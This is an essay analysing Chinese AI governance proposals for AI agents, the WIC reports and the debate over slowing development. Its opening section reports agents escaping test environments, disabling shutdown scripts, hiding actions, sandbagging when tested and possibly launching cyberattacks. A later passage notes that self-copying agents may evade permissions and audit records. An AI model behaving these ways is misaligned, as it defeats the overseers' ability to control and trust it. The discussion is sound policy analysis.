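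Wu and TC260 differ most on agents that resist control. In 2026 AI agents exceeded the limits of their tests and entered real outside systems. TC260 describes this behaviour, along with models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task and models that hid their actions or deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also warns that an agent may launch a cyberattack on its own in pursuit of a legitimate goal. Wu foresees agents acting without approval, but his March remedies mostly depend on an agent staying within its permissions and leaving an accurate record. If an agent behaves well because it recognises its trial period as a test, gradual authorisation could expand the powers of an untrustworthy agent.

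Wu's permissions and audit record would still help against such an agent if software it cannot alter enforced the permissions and kept the record. His proposals therefore need stronger engineering more than they need replacing, and someone has to check that engineering. Officials explaining the framework described combining self-assessment by companies, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). One of them admitted that regular professional testing of security guardrails was still lacking.

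In an interview excerpted in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (Li, 2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng said she expects the non-binding framework to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products. Zhang Yuting reported that in September a compulsory national standard on basic security requirements for agents was still in preparation. Until it takes effect, a company can ignore much of this advice without breaking a rule specific to agents.

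### Three measures from another academician

In April 2026 Zhang Yaqin, another member of the academy and dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, proposed a shorter list: clear labels on AI-generated content, a way to trace every agent to an accountable entity, and a ban on unrestricted self-replication by AI systems. China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (2026) quotes him on the shift from generative AI to agents. His proposals appear in the continuation of the article, which the World Internet Conference republished.

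Labelling would do little for the restaurant owner, whose problem is a false account number, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Zhang's traceability rule would help her more, because it would connect an agent to a company or person. Wu's audit record shows what the agent did. If the supplier's agent passed on the false number, she would need both the rule and the record to pursue a claim.

The ban on unrestricted self-replication addresses a risk that Wu's interview leaves out. An agent that copies itself to another computer may escape the permissions and the record its owner set up on the first. The word "unrestricted" matters because agents already create other agents to handle parts of a job, and a total ban might outlaw useful software. Zhang doesn't say what restrictions would be enough. Wu's principles suggest, as a reasonable minimum, that a copy should have no more authority than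 the original and should write to a record that neither can change.

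## How do Wu's views fit China's case for international AI governance?

Wu wants AI agents to share communication protocols. For agents that trade across borders, foreign companies would have to adopt the same protocols. He has not publicly explained how countries should reach such an agreement. There is no known statement by him on international AI governance, at the World Internet Conference or elsewhere. In his closest known remark, made when he received the conference's 2024 award, he hoped for more international cooperation on technology and internet governance in general.

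Wu's other known remarks at Wuzhen were about networks. In 2018 he spoke on the security of industrial networks. In 2019 he argued that these networks needed 5G's fast, reliable connections, according to a brief summary in BestHub's *Tech Titans Forecast AI, 5G, and Digital Economy Trends at Wuzhen 2019*. Jin's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026), a long review of the November 2026 summit, quotes two other members of Wu's academy on AI risks but not Wu, who may have spoken at a session that Jin left out.

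Wu Shenkuo, of the Internet Society of China's research centre, endorsed China's plan for governing AI worldwide at the 2023 summit, according to *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023), a news report republished by Tsinghua University. He is easy to confuse with Wu Hequan in English because Wu Hequan used to be president of the same society, but their surnames are different characters in Chinese.

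### What the World Internet Conference can decide

Six organisations founded the WIC on 12 July 2022, according to China Daily (2025): the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators; China's national computer emergency response team; the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC); Alibaba; Tencent; and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. Only the GSMA has its headquarters outside China. The Wuzhen summits predate the organisation, and Xi Jinping introduced his idea of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace" at the second one, in 2015, according to South China Morning Post's *President Xi Jinping tells Chinese internet conference he seeks keen eye on AI* (2023). The phrase is the summit's permanent theme.

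None of the founders is a government, although two are Chinese state bodies. The WIC therefore cannot make law or commit a state to anything. It can bring people together, publish reports, give awards and support projects. About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions came to Wuzhen in November 2026, but most countries sent only a handful of people, and nobody there was negotiating a treaty. People's Daily reported that Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech. His presence gave the meeting political weight in China, and it also gives foreign governments a reason to doubt the WIC's neutrality.

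The WIC does most of its AI work through a committee set up at the 2024 summit, its first permanent branch. The committee has more than 190 members from companies, think tanks and international organisations, according to a 2025 China Daily article.

### Two reports from Wuzhen

An earlier working group wrote the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence*, released at the summit on 9 November 2023. Many of the group's members came from companies, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, IBM and Intel. The British Standards Institution and the standards bureau of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also took part. Wu is not on the list of members.

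The chapter on risks starts with data. Models pick up prejudices from their training text, and they get worse when developers train them on text other models wrote. Users can also give away secrets. Samsung reported three leaks within 20 days of its employees starting to use ChatGPT. Models also invent facts. In a test by the company NewsGuard, ChatGPT produced false or misleading claims for 80 of 100 prompts. A flaw in a base model can spread to every product other companies build on it.

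The drafters also worry that people will stop thinking for themselves or become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and that some countries will fall behind. Arabic, for example, has over 420 million speakers but too little text and too few software tools to train good models.

That chapter mentions loss of control only briefly, as a danger when outside developers adapt a model they do not fully understand. It does not discuss a model that resists its own makers. Zhou Hongyi of 360 did so at the same summit, when Liu and Li (2023), reporting for *Global Times*, asked him about AI's long-term problems. He wondered whether a model more capable than people would still be content to serve as their tool. He answered that technology would have to solve the problem, and that nobody should stop developing it because of problems that had not happened yet. That position is harder to defend now than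 it was in 2023, because OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment.

The drafters recommend an international system of assessment and standards. They also recommend making AI output traceable, which is close to Wu's idea of an audit record. They do not assign either task to anyone or set a date.

The second report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, followed on 8 November 2025 and is about institutions. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. They warn that the world's AI rules are becoming more fragmented and set out four challenges for a global system, which China Daily summarises:

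- preventing and responding to AI risks, both accidents and attacks;
- allowing for countries' different needs and capacities;
- getting governments, companies and others to act together;
- overcoming obstacles caused by geopolitics and ideology.

They propose a system centred on the United Nations that would coordinate responses to danger, help weaker countries build skills, improve scientific assessment and strengthen compliance reviews. The reviews are the hardest part because reviewers would need the authority to inspect companies and state laboratories, which governments could refuse even if they agreed with everything else in the report.

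### The official Chinese case

The Chinese government had published its own position, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. According to Tsinghua University's page, the government used the initiative to call on countries to prevent risks together and to base AI standards on broad consensus. It also supported UN discussions about creating an international institution to govern AI, asked for help for developing countries, and demanded full respect for each country's own policies and practices.

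That last demand is hard to reconcile with the proposed institution. Xi asked the 2023 Wuzhen summit to respect "cyber sovereignty", meaning each state's right to control the internet within its borders. To halt a dangerous project in one country, a UN body would have to override that country's policy. Beijing probably has in mind an institution that coordinates and advises, although the initiative leaves this open.

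The argument about developing countries is stronger. Chen (陈柏珲), a Singaporean academic, told Xinhua in July 2026 that many of them lack computing power, data, trained staff and regulators. He said global governance may create a new technological inequality if it only restrains AI and does nothing to build up these countries. Yao Xu and colleagues add in a Fudan University report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), that only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough digital text to train a model.

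Chinese companies also gain from this policy. Yao and colleagues describe a Malaysian firm that runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open-source models. Writing about great powers in general, they warn that a small country that joins one supplier's system may become tied to that supplier's interfaces and data rules. China's help can have this effect on Malaysia even if it is useful.

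In July 2026 the government brought these themes together at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi told the opening ceremony that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. A few days later, a People's Daily commentary presented open-source models as China's way of breaking down technical barriers and helping other countries develop AI.

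Development and security also conflict most plainly in open source, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Wang Jian, the head of Zhejiang Lab, said at Wuzhen in November that the whole open-source community still had to find a balance between sharing and controlling risk, according to Jin.

### Should AI development slow down?

On 15 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about recent calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither accepted nor rejected the idea. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he wanted countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He repeated that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and mentioned the AI Safety Governance Framework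 3.0, published the day before. He said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should be the main channel.

Guo had a point about acting alone. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University figures that Yao and colleagues cite. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could soon overtake them, and the world would be little safer. But Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the Americans did. The UN also moves much more slowly than the laboratories. Its General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027.

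Zeng Yi gave a clearer answer seven months before Guo. In an interview excerpted in China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued that security, here meaning the prevention of accidents and loss of control, must come first in developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect. He said it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk irreversible harm.

Zeng thinks developers can handle leaks of private data and disinformation by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing them again. He considers superintelligence harder because a small difference between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. Developers now teach models values largely by having people rate their answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail with a system whose thinking people cannot follow. He hopes such a system could develop its own empathy and altruism,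 but its makers would still need a way to tell real altruism from a good imitation, and he does not offer one.

Zeng also assumes that superintelligence would be conscious. His argument would be stronger without this assumption, since an unconscious system with the wrong goals could do just as much damage.

Zeng says that a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without other countries. He wants an effective international institution and assigns more responsibility to the countries with the most advanced AI, which must include China on the Stanford figures. He praises the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's coordination of development and security, so he is not presenting himself as a critic of the government. But his "security first" rule differs from giving development and security "equal weight". If a laboratory could have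 a more capable model this year or a better-tested one next year, it would have to wait under Zeng's rule, while equal weight would leave the choice open.

By November 2026 he sounded more relaxed, at least in the headline of Xing's interview, which quotes him as saying that with *anquan* one can have both the fish and the bear's paw. In the philosopher Mencius's original saying, one has to choose between them.

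Wu has not taken a public position on superintelligence or on the pace of research. He agrees with Zeng that people should keep control, but he addresses his advice to widen an agent's authority gradually to users. A company could follow that advice fully and still build more powerful models as fast as it could.

### Which of Wu's proposals need other countries?

Suppose the restaurant owner who was buying cooking oil now wants olive oil, and her agent orders it from a Spanish cooperative's agent. She can set her own agent's spending limit without foreign cooperation, but Wu's common protocol helps her only if the Spanish agent uses it too. Engineers and companies can settle most of the protocol's details without a treaty, through standards bodies like the ITU, where Wu has long experience.

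The audit record is harder because, if the wrong oil arrives, half the evidence is in China and half is in Spain. The two records need compatible formats and clocks. The owner also needs a legal right to see the Spanish half, which may contain other customers' data, and only governments can grant that right.

Even legal limits on agents' permissions can become an international matter. Yao and colleagues warn that a company could run its agents from a country with lax rules and process users' data in another with weak privacy protection. Countries might then compete to have the weakest rules. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on minimum rules, such as human approval for large payments, and enforce them against agents that operate from abroad.

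At Wuzhen in November 2026, CNNIC's director, Wang Peng, spoke on a subject close to Wu's. He said that agents able to complete whole transactions across different systems and organisations would make supply chains more efficient and resilient, and he promised that CNNIC would build a supporting platform and help write standards. Jin does not report him discussing what happens when such an agent fails. Common protocols would also let a fault or an attack spread further, so countries that connect their agents would need a quick way to warn one another.

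This kind of cooperation may be the easiest to start politically. Yao and colleagues at Fudan expect great-power rivalry to block any complete global system for now. They recommend "interface-type cooperation" on model interfaces, data formats, testing tools and compatibility. They do not mention Wu, but his protocols would fit this well.

### Principles without enforcement

One objection is that forums like Wuzhen and Shanghai produce principles that nobody has to obey. A company can endorse all of the WIC's 2023 report, for example, without changing what it does. States have also discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 without a binding result. Yao and colleagues blame the consensus rule, which lets a few countries block the rest. China risks the same outcome because it wants AI rules to be made mainly through the UN and based on broad consensus.

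The usual Chinese reply is that the work has moved beyond principles. Chen and Gu say so in their headline, and the Singaporean academic told Xinhua that the 29 signatures in Shanghai showed global governance moving from initiatives to mechanisms. A new organisation with members is more than a declaration, but he mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or punish a member. Without such powers, the organisation can do little about a country that ignores it.

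A better reply is available for technical standards, the part of the problem that Wu has worked on. A standard can succeed without any enforcement, because a supplier whose agent does not support the common protocol loses orders. Restraint is harder to maintain without enforcement, because a laboratory that skips a long security test while its rivals carry theirs out gets its model to market first. Even weak international forums can therefore help Wu's protocols considerably, whereas the slower development that Zeng wants would need inspectors and penalties that China has not so far offered to accept.
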